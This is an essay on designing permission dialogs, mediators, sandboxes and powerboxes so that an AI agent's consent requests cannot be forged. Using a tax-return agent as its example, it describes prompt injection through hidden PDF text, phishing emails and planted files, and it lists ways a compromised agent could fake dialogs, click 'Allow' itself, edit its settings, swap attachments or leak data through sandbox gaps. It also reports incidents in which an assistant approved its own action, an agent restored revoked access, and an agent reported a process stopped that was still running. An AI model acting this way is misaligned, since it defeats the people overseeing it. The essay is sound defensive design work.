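# Trusted-path permission dialogs for AI agents: how to make consent impossible to forge

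## What a permission prompt must guarantee

A permission prompt is a question a computer asks a person before a program does something the person may want to refuse, such as opening a private file, switching on a camera or spending money. Phones and web browsers have shown such prompts for years, and AI agents now show them too. An agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by reading files, sending mail or running commands. A person who answers yes gives a grant, which has an object (which file), a scope (reading it, or also changing it) and a duration (once, or until some job is finished).

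Suppose an agent preparing a tax return asks to read one folder of receipts and, once the draft is ready, to send one message to the taxpayer's accountant. Both grants are narrow. The first lets the agent read that folder until the return is done, and the second lets it send one message, with one text and one attachment, to one address. But the computer also holds bank statements, medical letters and saved passwords, and the mail account can write to anybody. The taxpayer's answers protect them only if the agent gets no access beyond these two grants, even if an attacker takes control of it along the way.

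### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The easiest way to run the tax agent is under the taxpayer's own account. The operating system then lets the agent open every file the taxpayer could open, so it can read the bank statements even if it skips the permission prompt. Rights that a program has merely because of the account it runs under are called ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* compares them to a world with doors but no keys, where whether a door opens depends on who walks up to it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that wants to open a file supplies the file's name but no credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the program's account.

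Ambient authority causes trouble even in a program that nobody has tampered with. The standard example is a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called "nearly true". About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to write statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so they gave it a license to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing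 records.

None of the obvious repairs works well. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse to write to SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let the compiler choose, for each write, between its own license and the user's rights. This protected BILL, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities to choose from, and things other than files also needed protection.

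Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the operator who installed it, and could not keep the two apart. It used the operator's authority to write to a file that the user had named. A program is a confused deputy when it holds authority from more than one party and one of them tricks it into using another's.

He proposes fixing this with capabilities, unforgeable references that both name an object and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability to the statistics file, and the user would hand it a second one for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL has no capability for that file to hand over, so the trick fails before the compiler does anything. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, applies the same fix with existing Unix features. A small launcher program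 with limited rights opens the debugging file and gives the compiler only the resulting file descriptor, a handle to that one open file. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority makes the confusion avoidable but doesn't rule it out, because a program that tries each capability it holds until one works can still be tricked. Always passing the name and the right together rules out this kind of attack.

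For the tax agent, this means starting it with no access to the taxpayer's files and handing it a capability to the receipts folder. Something has to do the handing over, and it can't be the agent. That job falls to a mediator, a trusted component outside the agent that intercepts its requests, shows them to the person and carries out the answer. (A powerbox is a mediator in which the person picks the object, and the picking is itself the grant.)

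### How an agent becomes compromised

Hardy's compiler went wrong when a user gave it the wrong file name, but a document can be enough to mislead an agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in his 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only ever predicts the next piece of text from what came before. He compares this weakness with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop that with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the form's contents as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, and he calls these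 models "inherently confusable" deputies.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking them for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something odd about the document. A single quiz can't show how often this works, and the extra problem was harmless. But receipts are often PDFs too, and whoever issues one could hide text in it the same way.

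*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as at their human readers. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a planted text file, found by a security firm on a customer's computer, containing instructions for a coding agent to install malicious software. Both findings come from companies that sell protection, so they are better evidence that such attacks exist than of how common the attacks are.

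Besides mail and documents, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists web pages, comments on software projects, logs, tool output and the agent's stored memories as places an attacker can write to. It points out that many agents put all of this content into the same context from which the model proposes its next action. Some attacks need no planted text. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a third-party add-on for generating images contains hidden code that copies the user's private login key to a remote server.

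A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker controls, wholly or partly. In the tax example, the agent asks for the receipts folder before it has read any receipts, so that request may be honest. If one of the receipts contains hidden instructions, an attacker may in effect be choosing the address and the attachment by the time the agent asks to send a message. The taxpayer sees the same program, under the same name, giving an equally fluent reason. The mediator can't reliably tell the two situations apart either, so it has to handle both requests as if an attacker had written them.

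David C reaches the same rule by considering the potential damage, arguing that a designer should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call. Researchers mostly design this way already. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Fifteen of them state whom they defend against, and most of those fifteen treat the agent as the adversary because injected text or the model's own errors can misdirect it, though almost all the proposals assume that the agent is not malicious.

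The drawback is that the person can't rely on an agent's explanation of its request to know what it will do, even if the agent behaves properly nearly all the time. An honest agent can still get access to its folder, though, and the alternative is a prompt that works only as long as nobody attacks it.

### The trusted path

If the agent may be hostile, the permission prompt and the user's answer have to travel over a channel that the agent can't access. Computer security faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, someone sitting down at a shared terminal needed to know that the screen asking for a password was the real login screen and not a copy that another user had left running. The US Defense Department addressed this in its 1985 criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The Orange Book defines the trusted computing base as all the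 hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy, and a trusted path as a mechanism by which a person at a terminal communicates directly with that base. Only the person or the base can activate the path, and untrusted software cannot imitate it.

The criteria set stricter trusted-path requirements for higher classes of system. Classes below B2 require no trusted path. Class B2 requires one for logging in, and only the user may start it. Class B3 requires one whenever the user and the trusted base need a definite connection, such as when the user's security level changes. It also lets the trusted base start the exchange, and it requires the path to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Permission prompts for agents need the B3 version. The agent's request comes up in the middle of a job, when the taxpayer may be doing something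 else, so the trusted base must be able to start the exchange.

A trusted path guarantees both that the prompt comes from the system and that the answer comes from the person. No other software can produce what the person sees, or the keystroke or click that answers it. The Orange Book's wording about imitation suggests the first guarantee, but its definition also requires the second, because a program that can inject a click breaks the direct connection between the person and the trusted computing base. A system can provide one guarantee without the other. If a genuine system dialog accepts clicks generated by software, the taxpayer sees correctly who is asking, but the system has no way to verify who answered.

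Even a perfect trusted path is not enough for an agent's permission prompt. The Orange Book's examples, logging in and changing a security level, involve only a person and a system. A permission prompt adds a requester, which is the program, agent or service on whose behalf the system asks. Much of what the dialog has to display, such as the folder's name or the text of the message, comes from the requester, and a trusted path does not check whether it is true.

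### Five conditions

Together, these problems imply five conditions a grant flow must meet. Each comes with an explanation of how the tax example fails without it.

1. No other software can imitate the dialog. (One aid is a secure attention key, a key combination that only the operating system can receive.) Otherwise the compromised agent draws a window of its own that asks for the mail password "to contact your accountant", and the taxpayer types it in.
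2. The dialog names the true requester. Otherwise a currency-conversion add-on asks for the receipts folder under the tax agent's name, and the taxpayer says yes to a program they have never heard of.
3. A person gives the answer. Otherwise the agent, which may well be able to move the mouse as part of its job, clicks "Allow" on a perfectly genuine dialog while the taxpayer is out of the room.
4. The dialog shows the real action. Otherwise it reads "Send the tax summary to your accountant" while the address belongs to the attacker and the attachment holds the bank statements.
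5. Only that action executes. Otherwise the taxpayer checks and approves the right message, and the agent swaps the attachment in the moment between the click and the sending.

A single failure makes the taxpayer's answer worthless, even if the rest of the flow works. Failures can also happen without an elaborate attack. Michael and Roesner watched a commercial assistant approve the creation of an email draft on its own while its setting read "Needs approval". The defence is a mediator that accepts approval only from the person's own input, never from the agent's guess about what the person wants.

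The trusted path covers the first and third conditions. The requester's name, the description of the action and its execution need separate mechanisms. The last two conditions make up Consent Integrity, which means that the person is shown the action truthfully and the action they approve is the one that executes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* adds a related check just before a tool runs. The host compares the authorizations with the exact action it is about to carry out and proceeds only if they match.

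All five conditions apply to one request at a time, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the taxpayer has told the agent that the accountant must not learn about a medical treatment. They allow the agent to read the receipts, including the clinic's bills, and later to send the accountant a summary with a line for total medical costs. Both dialogs were genuine and accurate, yet the accountant now knows about the treatment. The paper's remedy is a ledger that tracks where data came from and presents each new request by its consequence, given what has already happened. The paper still requires a review to cover the exact action, so the ledger adds to the five conditions.

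## Choosing where the trusted component sits

Designers have to decide which component displays a permission prompt before they can word it. It could be the program that runs the agent, another program on the same computer, the browser, the operating system or a phone. A compromised agent controls part of its surroundings, and a prompt displayed in that part is no more trustworthy than the agent.

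*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that all of them involve people in security decisions. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval of individual actions while the agent runs, and 14 let people write rules in advance. None relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The position paper takes this agreement among vendors as evidence that agent security needs human decisions. Vendors may also like approval prompts because they are easy to build, so two of the paper's other arguments seem stronger: text that misleads the agent's model can also mislead a second model that judges it, and some of what a user wants never appears in the prompt. The survey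 may already be out of date, since *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) mentions deployed agents in which a language model approves actions.

These figures count every system that asks for approval at runtime, whether the request is a line of text in the agent's chat or a dialog from the operating system. Some of the written rules are weaker still. Five of the 14 production rule layers that Wang and colleagues classify depend on the agent's own model following them, so an attacker who misleads the model can bypass them.

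### What a compromised agent controls

Kodathala and colleagues start from everything the agent can reach: its memory and context, the tools it can call, every surface it can read or write (including its chat with the user), the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent that controls all of this still cannot produce the approval.

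- Write in its own chat or terminal. It can word a question there as it likes, and a "yes" in the same channel may not come from the person. The mediator should neither ask nor accept answers there.
- Draw windows. It can put up something that resembles a system dialog or cover part of a real one, so the genuine dialog needs a place on the screen that ordinary programs can't draw on.
- Read the screen. A confirmation code on the desktop is then no secret from the agent, and the mediator can't treat it as proof that a person answered.
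- Move the pointer and press keys. The mediator has to tell this input from a person's.
- Edit configuration files. If the list of actions that need approval is in a file the agent can write, the agent can shorten the list. The mediator should keep its settings under an account the agent can't use.

Few agents can do all five. A designer should list the ones that the agent's tools make possible, not just the ones it normally does. A tool that runs commands under the taxpayer's account usually gives the agent access to the configuration files too, and on some systems to the screen and pointer. A second factor can also be within the agent's reach. A passkey is a login key that a device stores and uses on its owner's behalf, and Kodathala and colleagues point out that one stored on the agent's own computer gives no independence from the agent.

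Researchers also differ on what "the agent" includes. Kodathala and colleagues count the model, its tools, the program around it and the computer. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, distrust the language model and the web pages it reads, but assume that the attacker can't alter the agent's code. That assumption is reasonable when the attack is hidden text in a receipt. But a malicious add-on, like the image generator that copied a login key, may run with all the rights of the program that loads it, so it might be able to alter that code.

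### No way around the mediator

A well-placed prompt is useless if the agent can take the same action without triggering it. Total mediation means that every consequential action must pass through the mediator. It is one of three classical requirements for a reference monitor, the component of a secure system that checks every access. The monitor must also resist tampering by the programs it supervises, and people must be able to verify that it works. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a mediator built to meet all three requirements. It runs in a separate process from the language model, and every tool call passes through it before reaching the tool's server. This holds only if, as the paper assumes, the mediator is the only connection between the model and the tool servers. An agent that also has an unrestricted command line can reach the network without calling any tool server.

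Operating-system sandboxes can close such routes. In a sandbox, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, places restrictions on a process that the process can't lift. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a server, so the kernel can block whatever the restrictions don't allow. The designer leaves one opening to the mediator. According to Wang and colleagues, Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) shows one way to restrict network access on Linux, which is to put a tool's process into a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and attach rules to the group's outgoing connections and messages. The kernel allows traffic to the mediator's address and returns a permission error for every other destination.

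The taxpayer's mail account is on a remote server, so the local kernel can't control access to it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) solves the equivalent problem for cloud services by having them reject any change request that lacks the mediator's credential. For the tax agent, this means the mediator holds the mail password and the agent never sees it. Requests that only read data need mediation too. When the agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can include a bank balance, which then reaches whoever runs the site.

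The mediator must also be able to hold an action while the person decides. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's computer, and runs it on every event in both directions. The monitor can stage a file change and discard it later, but it has to stop a message to an outside party before it goes out, because sending is irreversible. After a refusal, the monitor tells the agent, which would otherwise carry on as though the message had been sent.

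Total mediation is hard to achieve, and claims of it can be wrong. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026) reported that all 123 paths between agents and the system were mediated. That claim has since been withdrawn, because a rebuilt test listed 59 paths and found mediation on only 43, with six known gaps among the system calls. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three deployed command-line agents and found that a boundary enforced by one was missing in another, and that a process could keep running after the agent had reported stopping it.

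If a sandbox leaks, the agent can reach whatever lies beyond the leak without permission, while the prompts keep appearing as usual. The taxpayer may refuse to attach a file while the agent sends it out by another route. Kodathala and colleagues put such escapes outside their threat model, so the formal proofs for their design don't cover them. A designer can limit the damage by keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox, so that a leak exposes files but not accounts, and by rechecking every known escape route whenever the agent gets a new tool.

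### Five placements compared

The table below assumes the agent can open windows, take screenshots and generate clicks unless something prevents it. The compositor is the part of the operating system that combines all programs' windows into the picture on the screen.

| Placement | What a compromised agent can draw over, read or click | What the person has to trust | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
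| The agent's own program | Everything, if the attacker controls the program. If the attacker misleads only the model, any text the model supplies | The whole program, with its add-ons | Very low: the person answers where they are already working |
| A separate process on the same desktop | Its window, unless the desktop blocks covering, screenshots and synthetic clicks. Its memory is safe if it runs under another account | The mediator, the operating system and the desktop's separation between windows | Low: one more program to install, and a window that interrupts |
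| The browser's own interface | Nothing, if the agent can act only inside web pages. An agent that controls the desktop can treat the browser like any other window | The browser, the code that carries out the agent's actions and the operating system | Low for web tasks, but it leaves out local files and other programs |
| The operating system's compositor | Nothing, if the compositor keeps its dialog on top, blocks screenshots of it and ignores synthetic input | The compositor, the kernel and the device drivers | Low for the user; the developer depends on the maker of the operating system |
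| A second device | Nothing, unless the desktop mirrors the device's screen or can control it | The device, and the component that composes the question | Highest: the person needs the device at hand and has to enrol it first |

Kodathala and colleagues tested what using a phone for approvals adds. They built several ways of asking for approval as settings of one gateway, a mediator that runs on a separate machine. The settings differed only in the protection each left out. In one, the agent wrote the text on the approval card. In another, trusted code built the card from the pending action and displayed it on the agent's own computer. The full design showed a card built the same way on the user's phone, which also signed the approval.

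Who wrote the card had a large effect on whether attacks succeeded. Against a simulated approver that compared the card with the task, attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the text and 3% of the time with the trusted card. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the trusted card raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. Using the phone gave no measurable improvement over a trusted card on the agent's own computer.

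A phone is still useful if the agent might take over the desktop, and the paper lists a compromised computer as the weakness of a card displayed there. But a designer with limited time should first remove the agent's words from the card. These experiments used a simulated approver instead of people, so the numbers don't show how often a taxpayer would notice a wrong address. Floods of requests still succeeded against the full design 45% to 60% of the time, and moving the prompt elsewhere doesn't make people less tired of answering it.

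A phone also displays whatever the gateway sends it, so if the gateway runs on the desktop, an attacker who takes over the desktop can write the question the phone shows. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by running their gateway on a separate machine.

### Asking from the browser

A browser lets websites fill the page but draws the address bar and menus itself. Irshad and colleagues have the browser draw their approval card too, outside the page. Their browser reads the pending action from the form or button that the agent is about to use, shows the real destination, recipient and amount, and checks just before acting that nothing has changed. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without the card, depending on the language model, and never with it. The agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program simulated the user, and the researchers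 wrote the benchmark themselves, so the absence of successful attacks mainly confirms that the mechanism works as they intended.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) deals with pages that offer tools to an agent through WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page register functions, such as a shop's checkout, for the agent to call. A browser's security rules treat all the scripts on a page as one site, so an advertiser's script can register tools next to the shop's own. Under the draft, it can also replace or remove the shop's tools.

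Phalanx moves the register of tools into the browser. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script a capability, and only a script that presents this capability can change or remove the tool. The browser also monitors the tool's behaviour and labels the tool green, yellow or red. A green tool has a valid origin and behaves as declared, so the agent may use it directly. A yellow tool declares that it will change something in its surroundings, and its text goes first to a second language model that cannot call tools. A red tool has no valid origin, or the browser has detected behaviour that violates its declaration. The browser asks the user only about red tools, over a trusted path, which keeps questions rare.

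In tests, successful attempts to replace or remove another script's tool fell from 20 out of 20 to none. Hidden instructions in tool descriptions worked in 69 of 80 attempts without any defence and in none with the full system. For hidden instructions in the content that tools returned, successes fell from 42 of 80 to two.

The consent step is the least finished part. Lee and colleagues didn't evaluate it, and their prototype imitates the browser's layer with JavaScript. The request for consent can also come too late. The advertiser's script gets a valid capability for any tool it registers, so the check on origin never turns that tool red. The browser can do so only after it observes a violation, when the first harmful call has already run. The second language model might catch the tool earlier, but an attacker who knew that model's instructions got past its check of descriptions in 15 of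 16 cases, typically after one rewrite. For an action like sending mail, asking for consent based on what the action does is therefore safer than waiting until the tool looks suspicious.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects a host (the application that runs the model) to servers that provide tools and data. A client inside the host handles each connection. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026, and the MCP blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

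The Model Context Protocol's overview says that hosts must obtain explicit consent from the user before invoking any tool, but also that the protocol can't enforce this. This "must" isn't formally binding either, because it is in lower case and the specification gives the word that force only in capitals. The protocol's page on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), uses a capitalised SHOULD to recommend that a person always be able to deny a call, and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending them. The page leaves the interface to the developer, but it does say that clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, which describe how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

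The rules are stricter when a server requests information from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is making the request and offer a clear way to decline. To request passwords or payment credentials, the server must send the user to a web address rather than use a form in the client. The client must show that address in full, get consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the client nor the model can inspect the page or what the user types. This is the closest the protocol comes to a trusted path, but it protects the information a user gives a server, not the user's approval of an agent's actions. The requirement is also hard to meet on a desktop where the agent can take screenshots.

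Under the July revision announced by Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can supply its own interface, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. Anything the user starts there goes through the same consent path as an ordinary tool call. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) has the most exact wording and covers one-click installation of a server on the user's own computer. The client must show the exact, untruncated command, warn that it may be dangerous, wait for an affirmative action such as a click, and stop if the user refuses.

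The rules on tool calls don't specify where the confirmation appears. A host that shows the confirmation in the agent's own chat window can follow all of them, so a designer who wants a trusted path has to add one.

### The tax agent in two placements

Suppose the agent's own program asks for permission. The taxpayer starts it under their own account and agrees, in its chat window, to let it read the receipts folder. One receipt contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to prepare a message to an attacker's address with the bank statements attached. The program asks, in words the model supplied, whether to send the tax summary to the accountant, and the taxpayer clicks yes. More careful code would display the real address and attachment, which gives the taxpayer a chance to catch an attack that misleads only the model. But an agent with the taxpayer's ambient authority can skip the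 question and send the bank statements itself, using the mail password saved on the computer.

The question can instead appear on the taxpayer's phone. In this design, the agent runs in a sandbox that contains none of the taxpayer's files. Its only network route is to a gateway on another machine, which holds the mail password. A small mediator on the desktop opens the receipts folder to the sandbox after the taxpayer agrees. The same receipt misleads the agent, but the agent can't reach the bank statements, so it attaches every receipt instead. The gateway stores the message, builds a card from the stored copy and shows it on the phone. The taxpayer sees an unfamiliar address and declines, and the gateway tells the agent that the message wasn't sent. If the taxpayer had approved, the gateway would have sent its stored copy, which the agent can't change.

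The phone is a poor place to decide about access to the folder, because the taxpayer can't easily see the folder's contents from there. A sensible design might ask about the folder on the desktop, in a dialog that the operating system draws, and reserve the phone for approving the message, which can't be recalled once sent. If the sandbox's file restrictions fail but its network restrictions hold, the agent can read the bank statements but can't send them anywhere without an approval card appearing on the phone.

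## How a powerbox turns a choice into a grant

In both versions of the tax example, the taxpayer gave the agent access to the receipts folder by saying yes to a question. With a powerbox, the agent states only what kind of object it needs, and the taxpayer grants access by picking the folder from a list.

Most people have used the ordinary "Open file" dialog, which, like a powerbox, has them choose from a list. Seaborn (2005) explains what has to change to turn this dialog into a powerbox in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a message to the developers of a Linux toolkit for windows and menus. The two can look identical to the user, but an ordinary file dialog belongs to the program that shows it. It gives the program the name of the chosen file, and the program opens that file with the user's own rights. In a powerbox, the dialog belongs to a separate trusted component, and the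 user's choice gives the program the right to open the file.

### From request to capability

The steps below assume that the agent runs in a sandbox and that the desktop stops it from reading the powerbox's window or clicking in it.

1. The agent starts with no rights to the taxpayer's files. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposes limiting a program at this point to its own files and a small working area. The agent can do what it likes in that area, but it can't list the taxpayer's folders, so it doesn't know which ones exist.
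2. The agent asks the powerbox for "a folder to read". It decides when to ask, what kind of object to ask for and what reason to give, but the request has no place for a path. On Sandstorm, a platform that runs web apps isolated from one another, a request contains a description of the type of object and a label such as "your calendar, for adding events". The user sees this label later, when reviewing the app's connections. Because the requester writes the label, the review screen should also show what the object really is.
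3. The powerbox draws a picker in its own window and uses its own rights to fill in the list. The agent can neither add to the list nor see it. A component that can open everything is an attractive target, and Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, show how to give it less power. In their prototype, each application that stores content draws its own part of the picker, and the picker itself never gets access to the chosen item.
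4. The taxpayer picks a folder or cancels. The agent may have used its chat window to recommend the whole Documents folder "so that nothing is missing", but it can't make the choice if the picker accepts only the person's input. Seaborn warned in a follow-up message that the Linux window system of the time, X11, did not meet this condition. A program could send key presses to the powerbox, enter a file name and grant itself any of the user's files.
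5. The powerbox returns a capability to that folder alone. The agent can now read everything in the folder and pass it to anyone it can reach. It still can't open the folder next to it, and it doesn't learn what else was on the list. If the taxpayer cancels, the agent learns only that.

If the powerbox returned only a name, the agent would need its own rights to open the folder, as Hardy's compiler did. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, show how broad those rights can be using the Unix copy command *cp*, which must be able to open any file the user might name. A full path can also reveal private information, such as the fact that the receipts are in a folder called "Divorce".

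### Why a choice can replace a yes or no

Yee calls this approach security by designation, in which the system treats a person's act of pointing out an object as permission to use it. He contrasts it with security by admonition, in which the system shows a warning or asks for confirmation when a program attempts something risky. The system has no exact description of what the person finds acceptable, so it can't reliably determine when to interrupt. If it asks about something the person has just told the program to do, the question seems pointless, and people learn to dismiss later ones. Designation avoids the extra question, so someone who attaches a file to an email doesn't have to confirm separately that the recipient may read it.

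Designation also puts the decision at a moment when the person understands it. Someone who picks a file as part of their own work knows what the file is for, but when the program controls the timing of a permission request, the person may not know why it has appeared.

Seaborn gives the example of a downloaded spreadsheet that exploits a bug in Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program, and tries to steal the user's login keys. If the system asked whether Gnumeric may open the folder with the keys, one careless click would hand them over. With a powerbox, the user would have to find that folder and select it, and would have no reason to do so when a picker appears unexpectedly. The argument is that people can click "OK" without thinking, but are unlikely to select the folder an attacker wants by accident. Roesner and colleagues provide some indirect support. From two studies, with 139 and 186 users,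 they concluded that granting access through ordinary actions matches people's expectations better than the permission systems of the time did. That finding does not show that users would be protected from a program that lies about why it needs a file.

To apply designation, Yee advises designers who are tempted to ask "Is this action acceptable?" to ask instead how the person specified the action. They can then move the control the person used, such as a file list or an address book, into software the person trusts. When there is no object to point at, the person can still make a more informative choice than yes or no. Santa (2012), in *Intention Based Authorization Dialog Boxes*, proposes letting people select the intention closest to their own from a list. For an agent, the mediator would have to write that list, because a compromised agent could describe deleting files as tidying them.

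### What a fake picker can gain

Suppose the compromised agent bypasses the powerbox and draws its own picker. It has no list of the taxpayer's folders, but it can guess common names such as "Documents" and "Bank". When the taxpayer clicks "Bank", the click goes to the agent's window, and the agent gains only the information that the taxpayer clicked there. The powerbox has received no choice, so it creates no capability, and the sandbox still blocks the folder. Roesner and colleagues make the same argument about their gadgets, which are permission buttons that trusted software draws inside an application. A completely forged gadget can't grant the application anything, so they consider protecting the real gadgets from tampering more critical than helping users spot forgeries.

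This protection depends on the agent having no ambient authority. A forged "Allow" button then also grants no access, provided a mediator outside the agent controls access.

A fake picker can still do harm by asking for the mail password, which an attacker can use from another computer. It can also ask the taxpayer to paste in a bank statement, or tell them to choose the whole Documents folder when the next window opens. Designers can make the password trick easier to recognise if the real powerbox never asks for a password. The other tricks are a reason to also make the real dialog hard to imitate.

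### Narrowing a grant and giving it an end

A bare capability usually gives more access than the task needs. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, it gives full access to its object, without conditions or a time limit. To narrow that access, the powerbox puts another object, called a facet, in front of the folder and gives the agent a capability to the facet. A read-only facet lets the agent list and read files but not change them. A filtering facet lets only certain requests through, such as those for PDF files.

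Yee applies the same idea to mail with a "mail handle," which carries the right to send mail to one address. When the person picks a name from the system's address book, the program receives a handle for that recipient. A program with neither a handle nor a broader right to use the network can't send mail.

Grants also need a duration, and Roesner and colleagues distinguish four. The user's actions on the screen directly determine one-time access, such as taking a photo, and session access, such as recording a video until the user presses stop. Scheduled access, such as a backup every 12 hours, and permanent access continue without the user, so they are harder to limit to what the task needs. Only 5% of the popular Android applications they studied needed permanent access. For one-time camera use, their system takes a single picture and passes it to the application. The application never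 controls the camera, so it can't delay the picture until the camera points at something else.

An agent's task doesn't fit neatly into these categories. A grant that lasts "until the return is done" resembles a session, but the taxpayer may be away for days, and the agent's report may be the only sign that the work is finished. A compromised agent could keep its access by never sending that report. The grant should therefore end when the taxpayer closes the task, or on a date set by the powerbox if the taxpayer forgets.

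The powerbox can end a grant early by switching off a forwarding object. Redell described the method in 1974, and Miller and colleagues explain it as a pair of linked objects. The agent gets the forwarding half, which passes its requests to the folder and returns the answers. The powerbox keeps the revoking half. When the taxpayer withdraws the grant, the powerbox uses the revoking half to drop the reference to the folder. The agent still holds its capability, but requests sent through it no longer reach the folder. If the agent had passed the capability to a second agent, that agent loses access too, because it has only the same forwarder.

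The switch works only if all access goes through the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro note that their simple version assumes the object behind the forwarder never gives out direct access to itself. Folders have a related problem, because opening a file in a folder normally produces a new handle for that file. If the forwarder returns that handle unchanged, the agent can keep reading the file after the taxpayer has revoked access to the folder. Seaborn points out that the file descriptors Unix systems use as handles can't be revoked. The powerbox could instead read each file itself and pass on the contents. He thought this might be slower, but probably not seriously so for programs that read or write whole files.

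Even when revocation works perfectly, it doesn't erase what the agent has already read. The text of the receipts may still be in the agent's memory, or on the model provider's servers if the model runs remotely, and the forwarder has no control over either. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should also stop pending automated actions and, where a duty to delete data applies, trigger the deletion. For the tax agent, that means cancelling a queued message as well as closing the folder.

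Agents may also pass on their access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the resources that part requires. The tax agent could give a facet for one receipt to a second agent that reads handwriting. A compromised agent might ignore this limit, so a designer should assume that a grant to one agent extends to every agent it can contact. Passing on access can also be intended. On Sandstorm (2016), a user who adds a document to a shared collection can give all their collaborators access with one choice. A picker for such a collection should show who else will get access.

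People also need to find the control for revoking access. Roesner and colleagues suggest a control panel that the user can open with a secure attention key. Chromium's *Permissions for powerful web platform features* says that users may revoke access at any time and that the control should preferably be easy to find. Researchers working on agents have paid less attention to revocation. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. They also tested a commercial agent that gave users no way to revoke its access to a folder and restored that access when they reopened an old session. A powerbox can prevent both problems by keeping the control outside the agent and ending every grant when its task ends.

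### When the agent proposes the object

Designation works best when the person already knows which object they want. Someone opening a spreadsheet does, but someone who asks an agent to prepare a tax return may not have thought about individual files. The agent works out what it needs as it goes. A designer who follows Yee's advice and traces a request back to its origin may then find that it started with the agent. Yee accepts that designation isn't always feasible and that systems sometimes have to fall back on admonition.

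*CrabOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that people and AI share, treats requests from people and from AI differently. The system may directly allow a person's request to write to the document they are editing, while a broad change by an AI may need additional authorization. The system therefore has to know whether each request comes from a person or an AI.

The taxpayer can still designate some objects when handing over the task. If the mediator draws the box where the taxpayer describes the job, the taxpayer can drag the receipts folder into it, and the mediator can treat the drop as a grant. Seaborn considered drag-and-drop a very good way to transfer authority. The taxpayer chooses the folder before the agent has read any receipts, so hidden text in a receipt can't have influenced the choice.

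For objects that the agent turns out to need later, a designer can choose between three kinds of dialog.

| Dialog | What the agent supplies | What it gets if the person confirms without looking | Cost to an honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank picker | The kind of object and a reason | Nothing, because nothing is selected | The person has to know where the object is |
| Picker with the agent's suggestion preselected | The kind of object, a reason and a suggested object | The suggested object | Low if the suggestion is right, and the person can correct it on the spot |
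| Plain approval | The object and a reason | The object it named | Lowest, but the person can correct a mistake only by refusing |

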